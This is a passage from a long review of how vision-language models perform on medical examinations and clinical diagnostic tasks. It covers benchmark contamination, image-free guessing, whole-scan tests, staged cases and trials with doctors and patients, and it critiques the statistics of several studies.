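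The quiz also tests for exact wording, so it can miss paraphrases, and it did not include the images or check whether the models had seen the answer keys. Pokrywka and colleagues advise some caution because the original prompt names the dataset, but their dataset has no established name that a model could recognise.

A more serious gap is that they tested only one model from each family, which for OpenAI was GPT-5.4-nano. The quiz therefore provides no direct evidence about GPT-5.6, the only model that beat the human candidates, and larger models tend to memorise more. Contamination could explain all of GPT-5.6's lead of nearly eight points only if about 26% of the questions with human answers, or 65 of 252, had leaked with their answer keys.

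A leak of that size seems unlikely. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 editions of the LEK and the board examination. For the LEK, 169 of the 194 pages they retrieved contained the same or an equivalent question, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. The rest of the content was often behind a paywall. For the board examination, none of the top results had both a question and its answer. The official website also uses a CAPTCHA, which hinders automated collection.

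The search covered text but not images, and a page missing from today's top results may still be in a training set. Researchers can also undo the protection by releasing questions in their own datasets. Lasik and colleagues have published a benchmark of over 38,000 Polish questions, including board questions from 2023 and 2024. Developers of later models could collect these without visiting the examination centre's website.

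### Old and new examinations

The best comparison of old and new questions with images comes from Japan. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four models in August 2025 on the national medical licensing examinations of 2019 and 2025. They turned off web search for every model except Grok 4, which they told not to use it.

| Model | Training cutoff | Image questions, 2019 → 2025 | Text-only questions, 2019 → 2025 |
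|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 93.1% → 94.1% | 97.6% → 97.0% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 91.1% → 91.2% | 96.6% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 96.0% → 96.1% | 98.6% → 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 91.1% → 94.1% | 97.6% → 97.0% |

The health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. Claude Opus 4.1's training data could still include online discussion of the paper, because candidates sat it in February and the model's cutoff was the end of March. For the other three, recall of new questions from that paper cannot explain the scores. None of the four did worse on the new image questions than on the old ones.

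This is strong evidence that the models did not need to have seen a paper to score above 90% on its image questions, but weaker evidence that the 2019 paper had not leaked. With about 100 image questions a year, the margin of error on each model's change in score is roughly seven points. The 2025 paper was also somewhat easier, since 60% of its questions were answered correctly by at least 90% of students, compared with 51% in 2019. Within the difficulty groups, though, there is no consistent sign of memorisation. All four models did slightly better on the difficult questions in 2025 than in 2019, and slightly worse on the moderate ones.

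The Japanese radiology board examination allows a similar comparison for specialists. Miki and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, only about three months after that year's examination. The model got 88% of the 94 new items right and about 84% of the 233 older ones.

Lasik and colleagues found that scores on text-only questions from the English versions of the Polish graduate examinations did not decline in recent editions, including 2026. They also changed the format of many questions, for example by removing combined options such as "A and B are correct" and asking for every correct answer. Qwen3.5-35B scored 33 to 38 points lower on the altered questions, although its quiz values never exceeded 10.5%. The new format was probably harder for reasons that had little to do with memorization.

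Huang and colleagues could not make this kind of comparison, because their in-training examination dates from 2022, before all the models they tested, and they had no newer one. Still, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 64% on the examination's image questions is hard to reconcile with widespread memorisation of the answers.

A more sensitive comparison would need far more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,100 image questions from each period. Xun and colleagues' archive holds 9,646 image questions from Japanese licensing examinations between 2005 and 2025, or about 460 a year. That is enough old questions, but collecting enough new ones would take more than two years of examinations after a model's cutoff, and by then few people would still be using the model.

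High scores on new examination papers rule out only the recall of exact items. The model's training data may still have included earlier papers in the same style, a published image that appears in the new paper, or a question that was reused.

### Keeping the questions secret

Examination boards could avoid much of the problem by testing models on questions they have never released. Web crawlers cannot collect these questions, and boards already have data on how difficult they are for human candidates. *MIRAGE* calls for private or regularly renewed benchmarks because public ones eventually end up in training data. However, unreleased questions can still have clues in their answer options, and a model can still learn a board's style from released papers and practice questions.

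Keeping the questions secret also makes the results harder to check. A senior physician who reviewed 74 disputed answers to Polish questions for Lasik and colleagues found that three of the official answers conflicted with current medical knowledge. Outsiders need access to the questions to find such errors, or to repeat the test with another prompt or without the images.

Some researchers share part of their material. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which uses questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, comes with item identifiers, the order of the answer options and specialty labels. It leaves out the figures because the researchers don't control the rights to them. Others can use the identifiers to look up the questions because the Italian ministry publishes them. Identifiers from an examination board's secret question bank would be of no use to anyone outside the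 board.

Testing a proprietary model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it. The Italian study sent them through a commercial interface under its standard terms, and Liu and colleagues entered theirs in the companies' chat products. This does little harm if the exam papers are already published. Each test on a secret question bank, however, gives the provider the text and images, and the contract and account settings determine whether it may store them or train on them. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or another model could work out most of the answers. Golchin and Surdeanu warn that private tests alone are not a lasting solution.

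A board can run open models on its own computers without the risk that a provider will store its questions or train on them. For proprietary models, it could require a contract that forbids both, and use each set of questions for only one round of tests. Publishing the set afterwards would let others check the answer keys and repeat the analysis. The board would then need new questions for the next round, plus a few unpublished questions used in both rounds to show whether the new set was harder.

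## Diagnostic work that an examination question leaves out

An examination question can leave out most of the work of making a diagnosis even when it is new to the model, free of clues and impossible to answer without its image. Before a candidate sees the Polish head CT question, someone has already decided that the patient needs a scan, chosen an image that shows the blood and included the answer in a list of five options. The table compares answering such a question with diagnosing the same injury in an emergency department.

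| Step | Examination question | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to investigate | The scan already exists | A doctor decides whether someone with a headache after a fall needs a scan |
| Taking the history | The examiner has written down the facts that matter | The patient may be confused or drunk, and much of what they say is irrelevant |
| Finding the abnormality | One picture shows it | It may appear on a few slices out of a hundred or more, or there may be nothing to find |
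| Naming it | One of five options is correct | The doctor has to think of the possibilities |
| Deciding when to stop | Choosing a letter ends the question | The doctor can order another test, ask a colleague, or wait and scan again |
| Acting on it | Nothing happens to anyone | Someone calls the neurosurgeon or sends the patient home |

Boards can leave these steps out of their examinations because supervisors have watched the candidates perform them for years. Nobody has supervised a model like this, so researchers have built tests that include some of the steps. In every such test, the researchers still do part of the work for the model, and the results depend heavily on which part they do.

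### When most scans are normal

Scans in examination questions nearly always show an abnormality. Many hospital scans are normal, so a positive finding there is less likely to be correct, even if the reader's skill is the same.

Suppose a reader, human or software, flags 90% of abnormal scans (the sensitivity) and clears 90% of normal ones (the specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 scans.

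| | Half are abnormal | 1% are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 500 | 10 |
| Abnormal scans flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Normal scans flagged by mistake | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 450 of 500, or 90% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

If a share *p* of all scans is abnormal, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A flag multiplies the odds of an abnormality by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11.

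When disease is rare, the same reader is very reliable at clearing scans, since 891 of the 892 it clears are normal. But doctors would have to check twelve flagged scans, on average, to find one that is abnormal. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of the flags to be right.

If every case in a test is abnormal, researchers cannot measure specificity, and a model that always diagnoses disease loses no marks for it. This is a realistic worry because in the *MIRAGE* tests, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease much more often than it called an image normal, even though it was given no image.

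### Naming a disease without a list

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) removed both the answer options and the patient's history. They collected difficult cases from several institutions, and two board-certified radiologists selected 50, each with a single clear diagnosis. Readers saw one X-ray, CT or MRI image per case and had to name the most specific diagnosis they could. A partly correct answer earned half a point.

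Liu, Okuhara and colleagues tested four of the models on the image questions of the 2025 Japanese medical licensing examination in the same month, August 2025. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Reader | RadLE | Japanese licensing examination, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 83% | – |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% | – |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 96% |
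| o3 | 23% | – |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 94% |

The four models scored within five points of each other on the examination, but their accuracy on RadLE ranged from almost zero to nearly a third. A hospital could have learned very little from the examination scores about which models could name a disease from an image alone.

The missing options and history only partly explain the low scores, because Datta and colleagues also chose cases that separate experts from novices. Their selection may have favoured the radiologists too, since they included only cases that two radiologists considered diagnosable from the image. But the radiologists worked without the history, other slices and earlier scans they would normally have.

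More time to reason did not help GPT-5. In a separate run through OpenAI's programming interface, it scored 25% at the lowest reasoning setting and 26% at the highest, which took about six times as long. Its written reasoning often went wrong at the start. In one case, the end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this, described cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it correctly described signs of overinflated lungs and then called the chest X-ray normal. It also recognised two abnormal connections between the bones of a foot but reported only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

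Progress since then has been fast. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (November 2025) that the new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The trainees' overall accuracy can't be 45%, because the original paper also breaks it down by body system, and every figure is between 52% and 59%. The breakdown by type of scan implies an overall accuracy of about 56%. If that is correct, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. It was still far behind the radiologists.

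A second version in 2026 tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers now also rated their confidence or answered "I don't know" for zero points. A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, and a wrong answer given with high confidence lost the same number. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

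Under this rule, a confident answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A reader who was fully confident about every case would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists' score, and 69% to match Claude Fable 5's. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', so its lower score on the main scale must come largely from misplaced confidence. Open models and models with medical training answered nearly every case and were often wrong. Most examinations don't penalize such guessing, but a doctor who receives a confident wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one.

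### Whole scans and several images

When an examination question shows one slice of a CT scan, the examiner has already done much of the radiologist's searching. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much this help affects models' performance. Its benchmark, RadM-Bench, includes 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Models received the history alone, the history with a few slices selected by a radiologist, or the history with whole scans. A typical case had two selected images and 163 frames in the whole scans.

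For each case, a model listed five possible diagnoses in order. Two radiologists graded the answers, giving 3 points for a complete diagnosis in first place and fewer for a vague or lower-ranked one. The table shows the average scores of the four proprietary models.

| Model | History alone | With selected slices | With whole scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
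| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Eight of the ten models could process the whole scans at the full frame rate, and all eight scored 5% to 31% lower with them than with the selected slices. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better with a whole scan than with no scan. The researchers think the models struggle to find the relevant slices. That is plausible, but the models also received the scans as compressed video, which may have lost some detail.

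Even with whole scans, the models had some help, because a radiologist had reviewed each scan and set its brightness and contrast to suit the disease. Nobody can do that for a new patient before knowing what is wrong. No doctors took the test for comparison, and the newest models tested date from spring 2025.

The researchers also tested the models on 360 published teaching cases, of which 46% involved rare diseases, compared with 9% of the routine hospital cases. With selected images, o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the hospital cases, while InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, scored 0.48 and 0.75, so o3's lead shrank from 0.66 to 0.04. Some teaching cases may have been in o3's training data. The Chinese text of the hospital cases probably doesn't explain o3's lower score on them, because translating the histories into English lowered every model's score.

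*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely where models fail. Its MedThinkVQA cases, the set in which the longest option was often correct, have about eight images each in the test portion, and 30% include follow-up scans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the correct diagnosis from five options in 57.2% of the 720 test cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.3% and GPT-5.2 54.9%.

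The cases come with a radiologist's written summary of the findings. When four models received this summary, their accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points, and GPT-5's rose from about 46% to 88%. When GPT-5 had to write its own descriptions or summary first and rely on them, its accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points. Two experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44. Of those errors, 34 involved misreading or overlooking something in an image.

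This is good evidence that reading the images limits these models more than medical reasoning does. The gain from the summaries probably overstates how much, though, because the radiologists wrote them for teaching cases whose diagnosis they knew, and choosing which findings to mention is part of the reasoning. The scores can't be compared with board results, since Yao and colleagues removed cases that text-only models could solve and favoured wrong answers that another model had chosen.

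### From diagnosis to treatment

Patients need treatment as well as a diagnosis. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bones and Joints benchmark, which has 1,245 questions covering seven tasks. The questions come from Chinese examinations and from 203 real orthopaedic cases at eight medical centres.

| Task | Format | Results of vision-language models |
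|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | Multiple choice, text | GPT-4o 86.8% |
| Interpreting a clinical note | Multiple choice, text | GPT-4o 95.0% |
| Diagnosing from an image | Multiple choice, image | Leading models 20–40% |
| Diagnosing from the full case | Open | All below 60% |
| Explaining the diagnosis | Open | All below 60% |
| Planning treatment | Open | All below 60% |
| Explaining the treatment | Open | GPT-4o 3.9% |

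The missing answer options probably don't explain the drop, because the models did just as badly on multiple-choice questions that consisted of an image, where guessing would score 20%. Text-only models that received the radiologist's report instead of the image did much better at open diagnosis, with 83.3% for MedGPT and 70.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Those percentages match 25 and 21 correct answers out of 30, the size of the sample that doctors checked by hand, so they may be imprecise.

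The graders compared each explanation with one expert's reasoning, and orthopaedic surgeons often disagree about treatment for good reasons, so GPT-4o's 3.9% does not mean that nearly all of its treatment advice was dangerous. No other doctors answered the questions, so nobody knows how well a competent surgeon would match that expert. The vision-language models are also old, and the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

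Another test paired a patient's history with a scan of the wrong part of the body, such as a knee injury with an MRI of a shoulder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 35.0% of these mismatches and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Examiners remove such errors before a candidate sees the question, but hospitals sometimes attach a scan to the wrong record.

Radiologists also have to write a report. Gu and colleagues compared models' chest X-ray reports with those of radiologists and measured how much the findings and the relations between them overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.14, no better than GPT-4o's 0.15, while the specialised model MedVERSA scored 0.27. Medical models rarely lead on examinations, so the ranking of models can change with the task. MedVERSA may also have learned the style of such reports, which would raise its overlap without making it more accurate.

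### Right answers with invented findings

Gu and colleagues also read models' explanations and found correct answers that the models had justified by citing features that were not in the image, or an image they had never received. In other cases, a model misread the image and then reasoned carefully from the mistake. In some explanations, a model applied a plausible rule of thumb to a patient it did not fit.

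They do not report how often each of these happened, but the radiologists' ratings of GPT-5.1 on the Japanese board examination give a rough idea. At least a fifth of the model's correct answers came with a poor description of the findings.

On about 100 questions from *NEJM* and VQA-RAD, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. A written explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For some of the published examples, the researchers asked GPT-5 for an explanation only after it had answered.

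A program that grades only the letter of the chosen answer gives full marks even if the model describes the findings incorrectly. In a hospital, the findings matter as well as the diagnosis. If a model correctly diagnoses an epidural haematoma but places it on the wrong side of the head, it gives the surgeon dangerous information.

### Cases that unfold in stages

Doctors begin with little information and have to decide what to find out next. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, presented in stages. The models answered questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where many models failed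 more than 80% of the questions.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early. The scoring exaggerates this problem because it counted an answer as fully correct only if the model selected every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight possible diagnoses correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole list right only 27% of the time (0.85⁸). Errors don't compound this way on a question with one correct diagnosis. A regression in the same study estimates the gap in accuracy between final and differential diagnosis at about 21 points, which is still considerable but much smaller than the fully correct scores suggest.

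The final diagnosis also comes when most of the test results are available, so doctors would probably find it easier too, but the study didn't compare the models with doctors. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off, and newer models could do better with them on.

In these cases, the case writer still chose the questions and the tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) left those choices to the model. The Microsoft team turned 304 difficult *NEJM* cases into interactive ones. A model or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or model asks for. A third model judges the final diagnosis.

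The team also built an orchestrator, a program that has one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to wasteful tests. The table gives accuracy and the average estimated cost of visits and tests. The models' figures cover all 304 cases, and the doctors' figures cover the 56 most recent.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
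|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with orchestrator, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several orchestrated panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These are strong results. The models had no list of possible answers and had to choose their own tests. The orchestrated system did about as well on the 56 recent cases as on the older ones. Most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the system's accuracy. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis. The best of the 21 doctors who attempted the cases got 41% right, which was lower than GPT-4o's score.

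Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, and the orchestrator mainly saved money. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, it started with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the orchestrator, which suggests that settling too early on one diagnosis depends partly on how people set up the models.

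However, the test leaves out a crucial step for vision-language models. The gatekeeper reports scan results in words, so the system never has to find anything on an image. This is a large advantage, given how much written findings helped on MedThinkVQA. Every patient also had a disease notable enough to be published. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, and a system that investigates every headache this thoroughly would do badly in a population where most headaches are harmless.

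The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, and many of these patients would normally have gone to a specialist. They could not use search engines, online references or language models, because the published cases are easy to find. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. The result shows that o3 does better on rare diseases than a generalist working from memory. A comparison on unpublished cases with specialists who have their usual resources would be more informative about hospital care.

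Google's 2025 test of AMIE, its conversational system, came closer to an ordinary consultation. Actors playing patients in 105 scenarios chatted by text with either a primary care doctor or a version of AMIE that accepts images, and they could send skin photographs, electrocardiograms and medical documents. Specialists who did not know which was which rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 7 of 9 measures of handling this material and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy.

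Unlike the Microsoft test, this one required the system to interpret images during the conversation, which makes it better evidence for vision-language models. But the actors sent images from a prepared scenario, and a photograph of a rash is much easier to search than a CT scan. The doctors also had to work through text chat, which is normal for a language model but which many doctors rarely use, and they could not examine the patient or hear a hesitation.

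### The newest models

No study appears to have tested the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5 on whole scans or on unaided diagnosis from images. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* scores them on a narrower task, deciding which cases are serious enough to escalate. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case, and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious one for the wrong reason.

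Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest, at 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. A model that escalated everyone and always named the right danger would score 42.7, so the best models do considerably better than that.

Serious and harmless cases count equally in this score, so sending everyone home loses an average of 3.5 points per case, and escalating everyone for the right reason loses 0.5. If only one patient in 100 had a serious condition, sending everyone home would lose 0.07 points per case and escalating everyone would lose 0.99. A clinic choosing between these models would have to recalculate their scores using its own share of serious cases.

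## Studies of models in use by doctors and patients

CNS-Obsidian and GPT-4o are among the few vision-language models with both published scores on specialty questions and results from a randomized trial in a hospital. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher than CNS-Obsidian on the human-written SANS questions. From 30 August to 30 November 2024, Alyakin and colleagues also compared the two models at an NYU Langone hospital in New York, where neurosurgeons could ask for a list of possible diagnoses for patients they had just seen.

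### Seventy chats in 92 days

Most of the users were residents, but senior doctors could also take part. After seeing a patient, the user chose one image, such as a CT slice, and typed a one-line history with details like age and symptoms. The software randomly picked one of the two models without revealing which. The model listed possible diagnoses, and the user rated the answer as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers later checked whether the list included the diagnosis in the patient's record.

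The neurosurgeons handled 959 consultations during the trial but started only 70 chats, about one for every 14 consultations. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | CNS-Obsidian, 32 chats | GPT-4o, 38 chats | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 59.38% | 65.79% | −6 (−29 to +16) |
| First answer rated helpful | 40.62% | 57.89% | −17 (−40 to +6) |

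The standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). For the proportions of correct diagnoses, this is √(0.594 × 0.406/32 + 0.658 × 0.342/38), or 11.6 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 23 points. CNS-Obsidian could plausibly be from 29 points worse than GPT-4o to 16 points better. That range includes both zero and the 19-point gap on the SANS questions, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap carries over to patients.

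The comparison with SANS is also inexact because the trial used an early version of CNS-Obsidian. The published SANS score apparently comes from a version with more training, which the researchers chose not to switch to during the trial.

GPT-4o, one of the two models in the trial, also marked the answers. It extracted the diagnoses from each answer and checked whether the correct one was among them, which might favour answers phrased like its own. GPT-4o also listed more diagnoses per answer, which gave it more chances to include the correct one. Overall, 16.88% of the diagnoses CNS-Obsidian listed were correct, compared with 10.69% for GPT-4o.

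### Why a non-significant difference does not show non-inferiority

According to the paper's abstract, the trial demonstrated CNS-Obsidian's non-inferiority, with *p*-values of 0.38 for accuracy and 0.12 for helpfulness. These come from tests of whether CNS-Obsidian was worse. The high *p*-values mean that the trial did not show it to be worse, but a trial this small could easily have failed to detect a large deficit.

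In a hypothetical trial of ten chats, if CNS-Obsidian listed the right diagnosis in two out of five and GPT-4o in four out of five, the *p*-value would be 0.26, although GPT-4o did twice as well. A non-significant result is therefore not enough to show non-inferiority, because the fewer chats a trial has, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

A non-inferiority trial needs a margin, the largest loss of performance that users would accept, and researchers should set it before they see the results. They can claim non-inferiority if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. The paper's methods section gives no margin. With a margin of 10 points, the lower end of the interval for the difference in accuracy would have to be above −10, but it is −29. The researchers did not register the trial in advance, because the answers came too late to influence anyone's care.

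If both models were really right in 65% of cases, a trial would need about 360 chats per model for an 80% chance of ruling out that one was 10 percentage points less accurate than the other. At the pace of this trial, that would take more than two and a half years. If every consultation had led to a chat, three months would have been enough.

The researchers could also have learned more from the same 70 patients by running both models on every case, as they did for one published example. If only one model had been right in 30% of the cases, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would have fallen from 23 points to about 13. Only the helpfulness ratings required each user to see a single model's answer.

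Use of the chatbot was low. Alyakin and colleagues suspect this is because specialists want automation that reduces their work, and typing a history and uploading a picture adds to it. They expect doctors with a broader range of patients to benefit more. The low use also means that the 70 cases may not be typical, since users decided when to ask.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from a chatbot improves people's medical decisions. The study was text-only, and participants acted out a scenario instead of describing their own illness.

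Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

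| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

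Participants with a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the participants with a model did so, nearly half of the control group would have.

The models scored about 26 points lower, on average, when chatting with a person than when given the whole scenario. Missing information was part of the reason. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people left something important out of their first message, and only seven of those 16 added more details later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

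At least another 34 points were lost after that because participants often left out relevant conditions the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

These models are now old, and newer ones give better answers. OpenAI gave physicians unlimited time and internet access to write replies to health questions, then had other physicians compare those replies with ones from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026. The reviewers rated the model's replies higher and found that they failed to ask for missing context less often. That should help with the first loss in the study by Bean and colleagues. It is less clear that it would help with the second, because physicians'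 ratings don't measure what a worried person would do after reading a reply.

### Doctors with a model's advice

Doctors should be better than the public at telling a model what matters and at judging its suggestions. But in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, Goh and colleagues found that those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the model did well by itself. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Both studies of doctors used only text.

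Bean and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it. The system alone did better than either group.

Some arithmetic shows how a good model can fail to help. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases and a model in 90%. In 20% of cases only the model is right, and in 5% only the doctor is. If the doctor switches to the model's answer in a share *s* of the first group and a share *t* of the second, the doctor's accuracy changes by

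20*s* − 5*t* percentage points.

A doctor who always accepts the model's advice gains 15 points. A doctor who switches to the model's answer in a fifth of the cases where it is right and half of the cases where it is wrong gains only 1.5. An examination score gives some evidence about the 90% figure but none about *s* or *t*, which depend on how convincing the model is when it is right and when it is wrong.

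In a randomized trial at several centres in China, some ophthalmologists received suggestions from EyeFM, a vision-language model for eye diseases, before they settled on a diagnosis. They were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ophthalmologists without it. A 17-point difference among 668 patients is unlikely to be due to chance. However, results for patients of the same doctor are not independent, so a few unusually good or bad doctors could have affected the result.

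Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* and point out that EyeFM was built for medical work, unlike the commercial chatbots in most other studies. Its developers trained it on 14.5 million eye images of five kinds. Specialised training can't fully explain the trial's result, because CNS-Obsidian had it too and did not clearly beat GPT-4o. EyeFM also covers a narrower field and gave its suggestions while the doctor was still deciding. No trial has tested these differences separately.

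### Vision-language models and real patients' images

Eauchai and colleagues searched for studies, up to December 2025, in which vision-language models received both images and clinical information from real adult patients. Out of 11,026 records, 18 studies qualified, and the EyeFM trial was the only randomized one. Thirteen of the 18 had a high risk of bias, mostly because they had small samples and didn't test the models at other hospitals. None of the 18 measured how long it took to reach a diagnosis, although saving time is one of the main reasons to use such a model.

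Three of the studies compared general-purpose models with doctors. GPT-4V came close to physicians on 40 patients with eye diseases, and GPT-4o came close to radiology residents on 45 emergency CT scans of the abdomen. These samples are too small to rule out a large difference. At 70% accuracy on 45 patients, for example, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. In the third study, of 53 patients with tumours near the hearing nerve, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right in 18.9% to 52.8% of cases, while a radiologist scored 79.2% and a neuroradiologist 92.5%.

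Prospective studies, which enrol patients before testing the model on them, are especially scarce. They matter because researchers working from an archive can leave out unclear cases or poor images, even unintentionally. The review's three radiology studies were all retrospective, and none of the 18 was in dermatology. A prospective Belgian study gave three general models photographs of the voice box and clinical data from 50 patients, and all three scored below 30%. A Chinese one, with 372 people, tested a specialised model that uses ultrasound video to tell benign from malignant lung nodules.

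Other work in these two specialties has used real cases but has not tested how the model changes care. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, mentions SkinGPT-4, which researchers evaluated on real dermatology cases, and Flamingo-CXR, which writes chest X-ray reports. Clinicians found clinically significant errors in both Flamingo-CXR's reports and radiologists' reports. The review concludes that using models to assist doctors is easier to defend in the near term than having them interpret images autonomously.

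The studies support the claim that models do better with both images and text than with either alone, which examination results had left in doubt. All six studies that made this comparison found an improvement. GPT-4V diagnosed 67.5% of the patients with eye diseases when it had the clinical context and 47.5% from the photograph alone. Models rely heavily on the text for real patients, as they do for board questions.

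### Do better examination scores go with better results?

Bean and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models' examination scores and their users' results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios. For each of three models, they compared accuracy on a scenario's questions with the success rate of participants who used the model for that scenario. Across the 30 pairs of scores, the two measures were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

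The comparison includes only three models, so most of its variation is between scenarios. It therefore shows that examination questions can't predict which medical problems will go badly for users, but it is weak evidence on whether people would do better with a higher-scoring model. Each pair of model and scenario has about 60 participant responses. Samples that small can hide correlations, but noise on that scale cannot explain a difference between 80% and 20%.

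The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their success in choosing an action was only weakly related to that of human participants, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated. Tests with simulated patients, like some of the staged cases in earlier research, may therefore miss the failures that occur with real ones.

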